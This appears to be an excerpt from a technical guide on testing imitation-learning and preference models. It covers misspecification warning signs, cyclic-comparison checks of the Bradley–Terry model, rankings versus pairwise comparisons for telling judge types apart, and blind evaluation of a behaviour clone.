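More data won't help if no setting of the network can reproduce the person's behaviour. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* points out that much of the theory of imitation learning assumes some setting can. That assumption fails, for instance, when a robot without a rear camera has to imitate a driver's use of the mirror. One warning sign is that the model still fits its training data poorly as the network grows. The designer should also compare early recordings with late ones, since people's behaviour may change.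 *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several methods for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour assume the behaviour stays the same, so this check is also useful for internal-state models.

To test a model of comparisons, the designer can ask each judge to compare all three pairs from a set of three segments. Noise alone produces some circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts circular answers in about 13% of cases. It also predicts that, for any three segments, a circle and its reverse are equally common, so a clear imbalance shows that the model is wrong. The designer can then switch to a method that classifies pairs directly, though *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this means giving up a single reward.

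Judges with different rewards can each produce balanced circles, so balanced circles don't show that the judges agree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the different types of judge in a group, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. A designer who suspects such differences should collect rankings instead.

A judge can compare the clone's behaviour with the original recordings without knowing which is which. If the judge consistently prefers the recordings, the clone has lost something important. If the judge has no preference, the clone may be a good copy, but it may also have copied mistakes that the judge doesn't notice.
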